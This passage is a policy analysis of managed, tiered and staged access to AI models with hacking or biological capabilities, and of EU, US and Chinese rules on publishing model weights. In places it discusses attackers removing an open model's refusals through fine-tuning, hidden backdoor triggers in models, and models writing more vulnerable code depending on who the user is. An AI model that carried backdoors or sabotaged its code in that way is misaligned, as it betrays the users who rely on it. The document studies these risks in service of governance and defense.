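LLaMA is a clear documented case of people getting a restricted model without permission, and it involved a file that Meta had distributed. With a hosted model, intruders are more likely to use a vetted customer's account, as criminals did with ordinary Claude accounts. That account would give them the model without the public version's filters. The hardware keys that OpenAI now requires make stolen passwords much less useful, but they don't stop employees from misusing their own access.

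Anthropic says that the attackers who went after its unreleased model never reached it, but a company can report only the intrusions it notices.

### Why these cases prove little

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. GPT-2 and LLaMA aren't useful comparisons, because neither could break into a computer. Later models provide little evidence either, because defenders had already made repairs by the time those models appeared.

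The closest available comparison comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the public model Opus 4.6. But the two versions contained different code, and Mozilla's staff may have searched harder with a new and famous model. The comparison also shows how much a better model helps a defender, who would have had the same model under an open release. It does not measure the benefit of restriction, which is that attackers did not have the model.

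Counting attacks on the partners would not show whether early access helped. If the first 50 partners would normally suffer ten serious break-ins a year and early access prevented two, the drop to eight would look like ordinary year-to-year variation. Comparing partners with other companies would also be misleading, because Anthropic chose organisations that attackers especially want to reach and that usually have large security teams.

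The backlog of open-source flaws offers a fairer test. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Since it had to report them in some order, it could have randomized the order among flaws of similar severity, then compared how many flaws attackers had exploited in the halves reported earlier and later. That would measure whether early reporting protects users, which is essential to the case for a head start. It would not show how many attackers the restriction had kept away from the model.

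## Designs for tiered and assessed access

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided release by release who could use their strongest hacking models, and changed the rules as they went. Other researchers have tried to write general rules that a developer could apply before deciding how to release any model.

### From central access licensing to structured access

Many of the ideas behind these rules appear in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. The report asks whether researchers in sensitive fields such as computer security should assess the risk of a result before deciding how openly to publish it. It considers "central access licensing", in which customers use a service such as image recognition without receiving the program behind it. Companies already sold AI this way for commercial reasons,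 and the report asks whether the same arrangement could let many people use a capability while making misuse harder. It also suggests sharing AI research on hacking only among trusted organisations, which could use it to look for flaws. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview in 2026.

The contributors did not expect limits on the spread of AI code to succeed completely, because some people would not comply and well-funded groups could steal the code. They thought a combination of measures could still reduce the danger from less capable attackers.

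Shevlane developed central access into a general approach in *Structured access* (2022). Under it, the developer must limit what users can do with the system and prevent them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. A developer that publishes the weights cannot prevent modification, so later designs set their strictest conditions on downloads.

### NTI's levels for biological tools

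The most detailed rules for checking users are in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks. It covers models trained on biological data, such as those that predict protein shapes or design genetic sequences. It sorts these tools into four levels of risk and sets separate conditions for downloading a tool and for using it through an API.

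| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
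| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, using a tool through an API requires meeting the same conditions as downloading a tool one level lower. Carter and Butchello allow this because the host can watch for unusual requests, keep the safeguards in place and refuse to answer. Even just counting each user's queries can show that something is wrong.

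To choose a level, a developer compares the tool with a list of possible misuses, such as making a pathogen more virulent or disguising a dangerous sequence from companies that screen DNA orders. The level rises if the tool was trained on new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello would prefer developers to do this with biosecurity experts, but many academic groups have no access to such experts. Two careful developers could therefore put the same tool at different levels. Evo 2, for instance, resembles the example given for level 2, which would limit downloads to legitimate users. Its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data and then let anyone download the model. Whether that omission would bring it down to level 1 is a matter of judgement.

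The checks on people who want to download a tool become stricter at each level:

- **Level 2:** the developer checks an email address or telephone number automatically and confirms that the person belongs to an institution or group with a plausible interest in the tool.
- **Level 3:** the developer also confirms the person's identity, by video call or government identification for instance, and looks for publications or other evidence that they work in science.
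- **Level 4:** the developer also examines the project, using grant documents or a conversation with a colleague who knows about it.

Carter and Butchello took this approach from companies that make DNA to order. For the most dangerous orders, those companies often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

These checks should stop an impostor, but they are weaker against a real scientist doing dangerous work. Many of the researchers whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2026 would probably have passed the checks on affiliation and publications. A reviewer would have had to judge the research itself to find a reason to refuse them.

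After a download, the licence at level 2 would let people share the tool only with other legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it would forbid sharing. A licence alone offers little protection, since someone posted LLaMA's weights online about a week after Meta's restricted release. For the upper levels, Carter and Butchello suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a protected server that prevents copying.

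A developer can also publish the code and training data but withhold the weights, which limits access if training is too expensive for most people to repeat. At the rate paid for the $50 fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance*, repeating Evo 2's training would cost about $9 million. That would deter most laboratories and criminals, but not a government. Many biological models are also far cheaper to train.

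### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues covers general-purpose models with open weights. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so a company that depends on open release helped write rules that would sometimes require developers to withhold a model. The rules are recommendations, and helping to write them does not commit Z.ai to following them.

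Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together, including the deployment environment and the threat source. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and who will oversee them. An open-weight model could run on a hospital's servers or a criminal's own computer. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. These groups can help one another. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users.

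Enabling capability is what the model could help someone do, especially at the step where they would otherwise get stuck. For an open model, Tse and colleagues would measure this after fine-tuning it as a well-resourced attacker could. The last dimension, societal resilience, is how well people can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance by patching software quickly or screening DNA orders.

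A model becomes too risky when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and call for an overall judgement. By their reasoning, a model too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable later, unchanged, once people have repaired the software it could attack. Resilience also varies between countries, but people can use released weights in any of them, so a developer in a well-protected country would have to consider the least prepared places where its model might be used or cause harm.

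The judgement puts a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones release |

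Whether a model is restricted can depend on how its developer treats uncertain test results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, applied similar zones to the models of the time. None reached the yellow zone for hacking, but for most of them the testers could not rule out yellow-zone biological and chemical risks. A developer that treated this uncertainty as yellow would have had to restrict most of the models, while one that required proof of danger could have released them all. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results are out of date.

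A more basic problem with the yellow zone is that the developer can no longer check users or monitor requests after publishing the weights. Staged release therefore only delays the risk unless the model has moved into the green zone by the last stage. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai gave to vetted security partners while it held back the weights for two weeks. Maintainers in Project Glasswing took about that long on average to patch one serious flaw, so two weeks was probably too short for partners to find many flaws and for users to install the patches.

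### Other routes to open weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that models be released more openly the safer they are shown to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that lets them use the model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

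The idea of verified downloads comes from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give records only to approved researchers. The comparison is imperfect because a leaked medical record harms the patients it describes, whereas a leaked model could help attackers anywhere. A sandbox is a safer option than a download when it allows the necessary research. It would not suit a study like *TamperBench*, whose researchers needed to alter models in ways they chose, unless the host permitted those methods.

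The American company Thinking Machines proposes widening access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. Defenders would first use a hosted version to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's machines, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get a monitored service before anyone could download the weights. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option the evidence supported, which might mean never publishing the weights.

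Offering hosted fine-tuning before open release is useful because the host can see what customers can do with an altered model while it can still cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it would benefit if other developers adopted this stage. Seeing little misuse during this stage is weak evidence that few people will misuse the open model, because people who plan an attack have good reason to avoid a monitored service if they expect to download the weights a few months later.

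Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to advance, what should stop it, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision to widen access followed the plan or resulted from commercial pressure.

### One model under two designs

To compare the designs, suppose a company has trained a language model that is strong at coding and moderate in biology. With its refusals removed and some further training, the model can turn 40 of 100 known software flaws into working exploits. The best downloadable model can exploit 20 of them, and the best closed model 70. In biology, the company's model is about as good as existing open models at explaining why an experiment failed, and it learned from published papers rather than new laboratory data.

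Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the company would consider who could use the exploits and how quickly their targets could respond. If the weights fit on one server, a small professional team could remove the model's refusals and share the result. Many hospitals and small firms would still be running unpatched software. Hacking seems to belong in the yellow zone, though the exact red lines are in a companion document and another assessor might be stricter. Biology looks green because the model adds little to what people can already download. The company could offer a hosted service and give security firms early access, but it would not yet publish the weights.

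NTI's levels are meant for tools trained on biological data, so a general language model technically falls outside them. If the company applied them to the model's biological capabilities, level 2 would be reasonable, since the model covers many subjects but has no new data and no proven ability to design anything.

| | Concordia AI and Z.ai | NTI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that decides the result | Hacking | Biology |
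| Result | Yellow zone | Level 2 |
| Hosted service | Yes, in stages or with restrictions | Yes, for anyone |
| Download | Not for the public until the risk falls | Anyone with a legitimate affiliation |
| Possible reason for a later change | Defenders have repaired more software | New evidence of what the model can do |

Both designs favour a hosted service over an unrestricted download, but they disagree about who may hold the weights. Under NTI's levels, a biologist with a university email address could download the model and get its hacking ability too. A developer whose model has more than one dangerous capability therefore has to follow the strictest result.

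*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) assigns a model to the highest of three tiers indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, or its purpose and safety record. Nobody outside the developer could download a model in the top tier. If a model useful to biologists were placed there because it can also hack, they could still use it through a host that blocks its hacking functions, but they could not get the weights, which contain all its capabilities.

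The example also shows a weakness in how Tse and colleagues decide how much testing a model needs. They recommend lighter checks for models well below the level of the best closed models. The developer of the invented model, which scores 40 against a closed model's 70, might therefore argue for a light check, even though releasing it would double what attackers can do with a downloaded model. If attackers cannot get past the closed model's safeguards, the best open model is the more relevant comparison.

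### Who sets the thresholds

Neither NTI's levels nor the four dimensions set a test score above which a model counts as too dangerous. The developer usually decides, and it may lose money by not releasing the model. Özcan and colleagues object that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They cite an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher on general tests than Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic had judged a possible biological and chemical risk. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can do well on general tests and still be far behind in a particular dangerous skill, as was later the case with Kimi K3. Their broader objection still holds, because the two companies used different tests and limits.

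Toh and Jain compare three options for who should assign access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have more authority, but their rules are slow to change and often crude. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, could certify each decision against published tests. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, and Özcan and colleagues also want the institutes to lead in setting limits. However, Özcan and colleagues say the institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on the most advanced models and Singapore's more concerned with particular applications.

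An independent assessor also needs a clear rule to apply. Developers could borrow a practice from uplift trials and announce the test, the limit and the consequence before they see any results. The company in the example might have promised to give the model only to vetted users if it exploited more than 30 of the 100 flaws. When the model exploited 40, the company could not easily have decided that 40 was safe enough. Any fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, but outsiders could at least see when the company had changed it.

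### The cost to honest users

Strict checks will turn away some people with good reasons to use a model, though Carter and Butchello do not estimate how many. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them intend harm. If reviewers identify nine of those ten and reject 5% of everyone else, they will refuse about 500 honest people, or 55 for each attacker they stop.

Tiers reduce this problem by limiting the strictest checks to a few tools. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels, and a rejected applicant could still use the less dangerous ones. Access to those tools helps less when the person needs the refused function, as Hugging Face found during its July break-in. Developers could measure the problem by asking reputable scientists and security workers to apply without telling the reviewers that the applications are tests, then publishing how many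 they refused and how long the others waited.

Those results should be broken down by country because, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge, tests of legitimacy often favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had already warned that exclusive access could entrench social inequality, but also that access for everyone could help non-experts create a pandemic virus. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommended common procedures for granting researchers access, perhaps through America's National AI Research Resource. Common procedures would make decisions more consistent, but an American programme would not necessarily help a laboratory in Kenya.

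Supporters of managed access reply that a hosted service can reach more people than a download, because users need neither expensive processors nor the skill to install the model. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted human reviewers instead of automatic checks, so that unusual circumstances could be taken into account. These measures address concerns about cost and bias better than concerns about dependence. A foreign government can cut off a hosted service overnight, as the Trump administration's order on Fable 5 showed, but it cannot delete a model that someone has already downloaded. A platform run by an international body would be less exposed to one government's decisions. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to building one for its own biological tools.

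Privacy is hard to reconcile with monitoring. A drug company may not want a host to see which molecules it is studying. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some scientists might refuse to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

A host can reduce the intrusion by separating identity from use. A university could confirm that someone is a legitimate researcher and give them a code, so that the host sees the requests but not the name. The university would reveal the name only if the requests caused serious alarm. This would protect scientists from casual curiosity, but not from a government that could compel both organisations to hand over their records. Someone who needs complete secrecy would still have to run the model on a private machine. NTI's rules would let an approved scientist download even a level 4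 tool, but only after identifying themselves and describing the project to the developer.

### Incumbents and outsiders

Large companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2018 against using concerns about misuse as an excuse when the real motive is competition. It said that anyone who restricts access should explain why publicly, so that others can evaluate the reasons.

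A company's access conditions can reveal something about its motives. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein model, through a hosted service, but gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. This protects its business, but it excludes harmless start-ups and could admit an academic who wanted to do harm. A condition meant to prevent misuse should screen people for what they might do with the model, whether or not they compete with its developer.

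Even well-designed rules can favour large companies because checking users and hosting models costs money. Carter and Butchello found that small organisations worried about computing and legal fees, while American national laboratories were confident they could manage. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting for developers who follow the rules, and standard licences that small groups can reuse. This would lower costs for small developers, and a threshold based on dangerous abilities would leave most of them outside the strict tiers. But a company could still lobby for a threshold just above its own model and below a competitor's.

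Developers who ignore the rules present a bigger problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had written their own safety policies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish many of the strongest open models, were not among them. Z.ai has since helped write the framework with Concordia AI, so the list is a poor guide to what these companies will accept in future. If even one of them published the kind of model that the others were withholding, attackers could download it.

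Restricting access can still be worthwhile if some developers don't take part, because the months before they catch up give defenders time to prepare for hacking. That delay helps much less against biological weapons, which could do the most harm, so the case for voluntary tiers is weakest for them.

Tse and colleagues want the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, to verify users once a developer has released the weights. These sites could also refuse to host a model that its developer had not tested. That would make casual misuse less convenient, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on a model do not reliably carry over to altered copies that others upload. A determined developer could also publish the weights on its own website, which only a government with authority over that developer could forbid.

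## Laws and government policy on open release

The European Union, the United States and China all let developers publish a model's weights without a licence, but they ask different things of developers first. EU law requires developers to test the models trained with the most compute. The US federal government mostly invites companies to cooperate. The Chinese government promotes open release, while officials and scholars discuss limits on it.

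### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as offering the model. Under Article 53, a developer must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

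The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer does not have to publish the training code, so the Act requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition does. Some well-known open-weight models would still not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires one, so K3 probably doesn't qualify.

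The relief does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance is harder to ensure after release.

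Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that publishes the weights must do most of this before release, because afterwards it will usually learn of an incident only if someone else reports it.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP works unevenly. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × the number of weights used for each token × the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training that model on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Act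 therefore presumes systemic risk for the Llama model but not for R1, even though R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it must first examine the model's abilities and reach.

The duties also rarely apply to people who alter a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally has a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who does this and uploads the altered model therefore has no duty under these provisions to test it, though criminal law still applies to anyone who uses it for a crime.

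The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The recall power was designed for ordinary products. The Commission could use it to make a company take down its own download page, but not to retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

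The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, makes a further concession to open release. It excuses developers from securing a model against theft if a more capable model is already available for download. The exemption is sensible for any one company, since thieves would gain little, but each strong open release lowers the security that the code requires of closed developers.

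### American policy from 2024 to the June 2026 order

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the report that President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for. The NTIA looked at marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to act if a model crossed one. The plan depended on officials continuing to monitor the evidence and having a restriction ready when they needed it.

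The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to open models. It described them as valuable for start-ups, research and businesses with sensitive data, and as a way to spread American values abroad. It left developers to choose between open and closed release, and proposed helping academics and small firms get computing power. It also called for CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, but did not make open release conditional on those evaluations.

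Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April 2026 led to an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency to use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for publishing a model.

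An earlier draft allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, an investor who advised the president on AI, called the change "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He also understood the order to cover only large jumps in hacking ability, not each new version of an existing model. Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a jump, as the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows.

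The procedure suits a closed model, which a company can show to the government, then to partners, then to the public. An open release may have no partner stage, and the order doesn't specify when the 30 days would begin in that case.

Some states have gone further than Congress. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes no exception for open weights. It applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not set a level of danger above which a developer must keep a model's weights private.

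### What the August framework exempts

In August 2026 several news organisations reported that the voluntary tests would not cover Chinese open-weight models. The evidence is good but unofficial. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, relies on people familiar with a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August. The framework was unpublished at the time, and the article says it might stay private.

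*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the policy would exempt open-weight models in general, not only the lower-cost ones mentioned in the headline. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions American open-weight models in its headline and adds that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

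The decision changed little for Chinese developers, since an American president could hardly have expected them to volunteer. American officials can download and test the models anyway once they are public. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the government's testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

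The exemption has more effect on American companies that publish weights. It leaves them out of advance testing, although only their releases are irreversible. The administration may reason that open models trail closed ones that officials have already examined, so another test would reveal little. But a weaker open model can still help attackers whom the closed models' safeguards block.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible system by arguing that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. That might well be true of a detailed list of tests, but a duty to test before publishing would stay current for longer, because officials could update the tests without changing the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent regulator modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, which would give companies a large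 say in safety reviews.

### Bills, recommendations and a disclosure plan

Congress and the administration have since considered several measures. Some depend on what a model can do, others on where its developer is based.

| Measure | What decides whether it applies | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Hacking ability | In force, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | What the system can do | Introduced 23 July; awaiting a committee hearing in September |
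| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Developer's nationality | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September |
| House committees' 12 recommendations | Mostly the developer's nationality | Published 20 November; not enacted |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Developer's nationality | Under discussion in November |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Copying by entities in China or Russia | Proposed in April |

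The FRONTIER Act is closest to the EU's approach. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill would require companies that train the most capable systems to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. It would also turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-wrote the bill, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a larger package.

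The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote American open models. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the Commerce Department would look for barriers to their adoption and help start-ups work with the government. The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, weak safeguards, threats to personal data and the potential to help with biological or nuclear weapons, and it would publish its findings. Only models from American developers could count as "qualified". The bill would still need approval from the full committee, both houses of Congress and the president.

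The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor made the most far-reaching proposals. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mint reports that this would build on an order, made public in October, excluding DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. The committees also want a list of the AI components in each product, so buyers can tell when a product contains a Chinese model under another name. Other recommendations cover reporting incidents, sharing information about threats and punishing unauthorised distillation.

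The committees propose a national effort to build American models to replace the Chinese ones, with public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to leading closed models for training. Such access would allow a form of distillation with the consent of the closed models' developers. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* points out that the investigation did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to an attack or a leak.

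The disclosure plan is the least certain. In November, the Hindustan Times carried a Reuters report that Treasury and White House science officials had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people described the plan to Reuters, which could not tell whether it was gaining support. The plan would use embarrassment to discourage companies from using Chinese models, without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters had also found an Alibaba model running on a federal website that lets people search proposed regulations, so the government might have to disclose its own use.

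### When the developer's nationality matters

*Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the Open-Source AI Leadership Act a double standard because the act promotes American models and publicises the risks only of foreign ones. The criticism is fair for dangerous capabilities. A recipe for growing a virus is equally useful to a terrorist whether it comes from a Chinese or an American model, so the same test should apply to both.

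A model's nationality is more relevant to whether a business using it can trust it. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a New York research organisation, collects the evidence. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. A developer could also hide a backdoor, an instruction that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears, though the institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a Chinese state backdoor in any model.

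Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. Airbnb runs its copies of Qwen in the United States, which addresses the worry about customers' data going to China. A model that writes flawed code would do so on any server, but buyers can test for that, and they could run the same tests on American models.

Rules based on a model's country of origin protect its users but do little to stop attacks that use it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring that model from the banks' systems would not have stopped the attacker from using it.

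### China's support for open release and the debate on limits

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and warned about AI in the same speech, according to The Wire China. His government supports open source for several reasons. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains that Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones and benefit when programmers elsewhere improve their models. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights are public. The army, banks and government offices can also run such a model on secret data without depending on a foreign supplier.

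China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, mainly cover services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register. A company that only uploads weights probably falls outside these rules, though most large Chinese developers also run a public service.

In September 2025, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework warns that flaws in an open model can spread to models built on it, and that open release can make it easier for criminals to train harmful models. It is guidance and is not legally binding.

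Some Chinese scholars want firm limits on open release. At a May discussion hosted by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the condition about finding flaws would cover almost every good coding model, so regulators would have to define how much help a model may give.

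These proposals also mix two aims: Huang's list concerns the harm a model could do regardless of who uses it, while export controls would keep valuable technology from foreigners even if it were harmless. China's Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and officials there raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on a tiered system, but they acknowledge that no such system has become law.

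An engineer at Zhipu said that publishing today's largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to use them at a threatening scale and the United States has better models. The engineer was addressing threats from states, not criminals. In Anthropic's test, the small version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 produced a working Chrome exploit for about $20.

Suppose a company is about to publish an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is very good at hacking.

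| Where the rules come from | What the company must do before publishing |
|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks |
| United States, federal | Nothing; open models are reportedly outside the voluntary tests |
| California | Nothing under SB 53, because the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP |
| China | Probably nothing, unless it also offers a public service there |

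### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes a voluntary way to increase the supply of American open models. American AI companies want to cooperate against security threats, including large-scale distillation, but cooperation between rivals can violate competition law. They have asked Congress for a "safe harbor" that would protect such cooperation from lawsuits. Under the institute's plan, a company that used this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

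The institute argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular and so hard to plan around. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese models had one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American ones.

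The proposal's main difficulty is the evaluation. The institute admits that a suitable model must be strong enough to beat Chinese rivals and safe enough to publish, without giving away the company's secrets. It thinks the range of such models is narrow. There may be no suitable coding models. GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits, so an American model good enough to replace it might have hacking abilities like those that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April.

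An evaluator with a fixed limit would reject such a model, and the company would miss its scheduled release. An evaluator who counted only marginal risk might approve it because GLM-5.3 was already available. The law would have to specify which standard applies and whether a company keeps its protection when its models fail. A smaller model that is good at summarising and translation would be easier to release and would still serve a business like Airbnb.

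### Weights already published abroad

Once a foreign developer has published a model, another government has only indirect ways to limit its use. It can keep the model out of its own offices, sanction the developer, and order websites and hosting companies under its authority to stop offering it. It can also prosecute people who use the model for crimes, and the June order tells the attorney general to prioritize such prosecutions for hacking. These measures don't delete existing copies, and the government doesn't know who has them.

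American export law is poorly suited to controlling the open release of model weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, since abandoned, covered only the weights of closed models, and Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced it. A new rule could stop American companies from exporting weights, but a Chinese company that uploads its own model to a Chinese website exports nothing from the United States.

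Only the developer's own government can reliably require tests before a model is first uploaded. If Beijing adopted Huang's list, it could stop Zhipu from publishing its next model but could not recall GLM-5.3. A government facing a model that has already been released can still protect the likely targets, and patching a software flaw helps protect them from attacks that exploit it, wherever the attacker's model came from. The June order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools.
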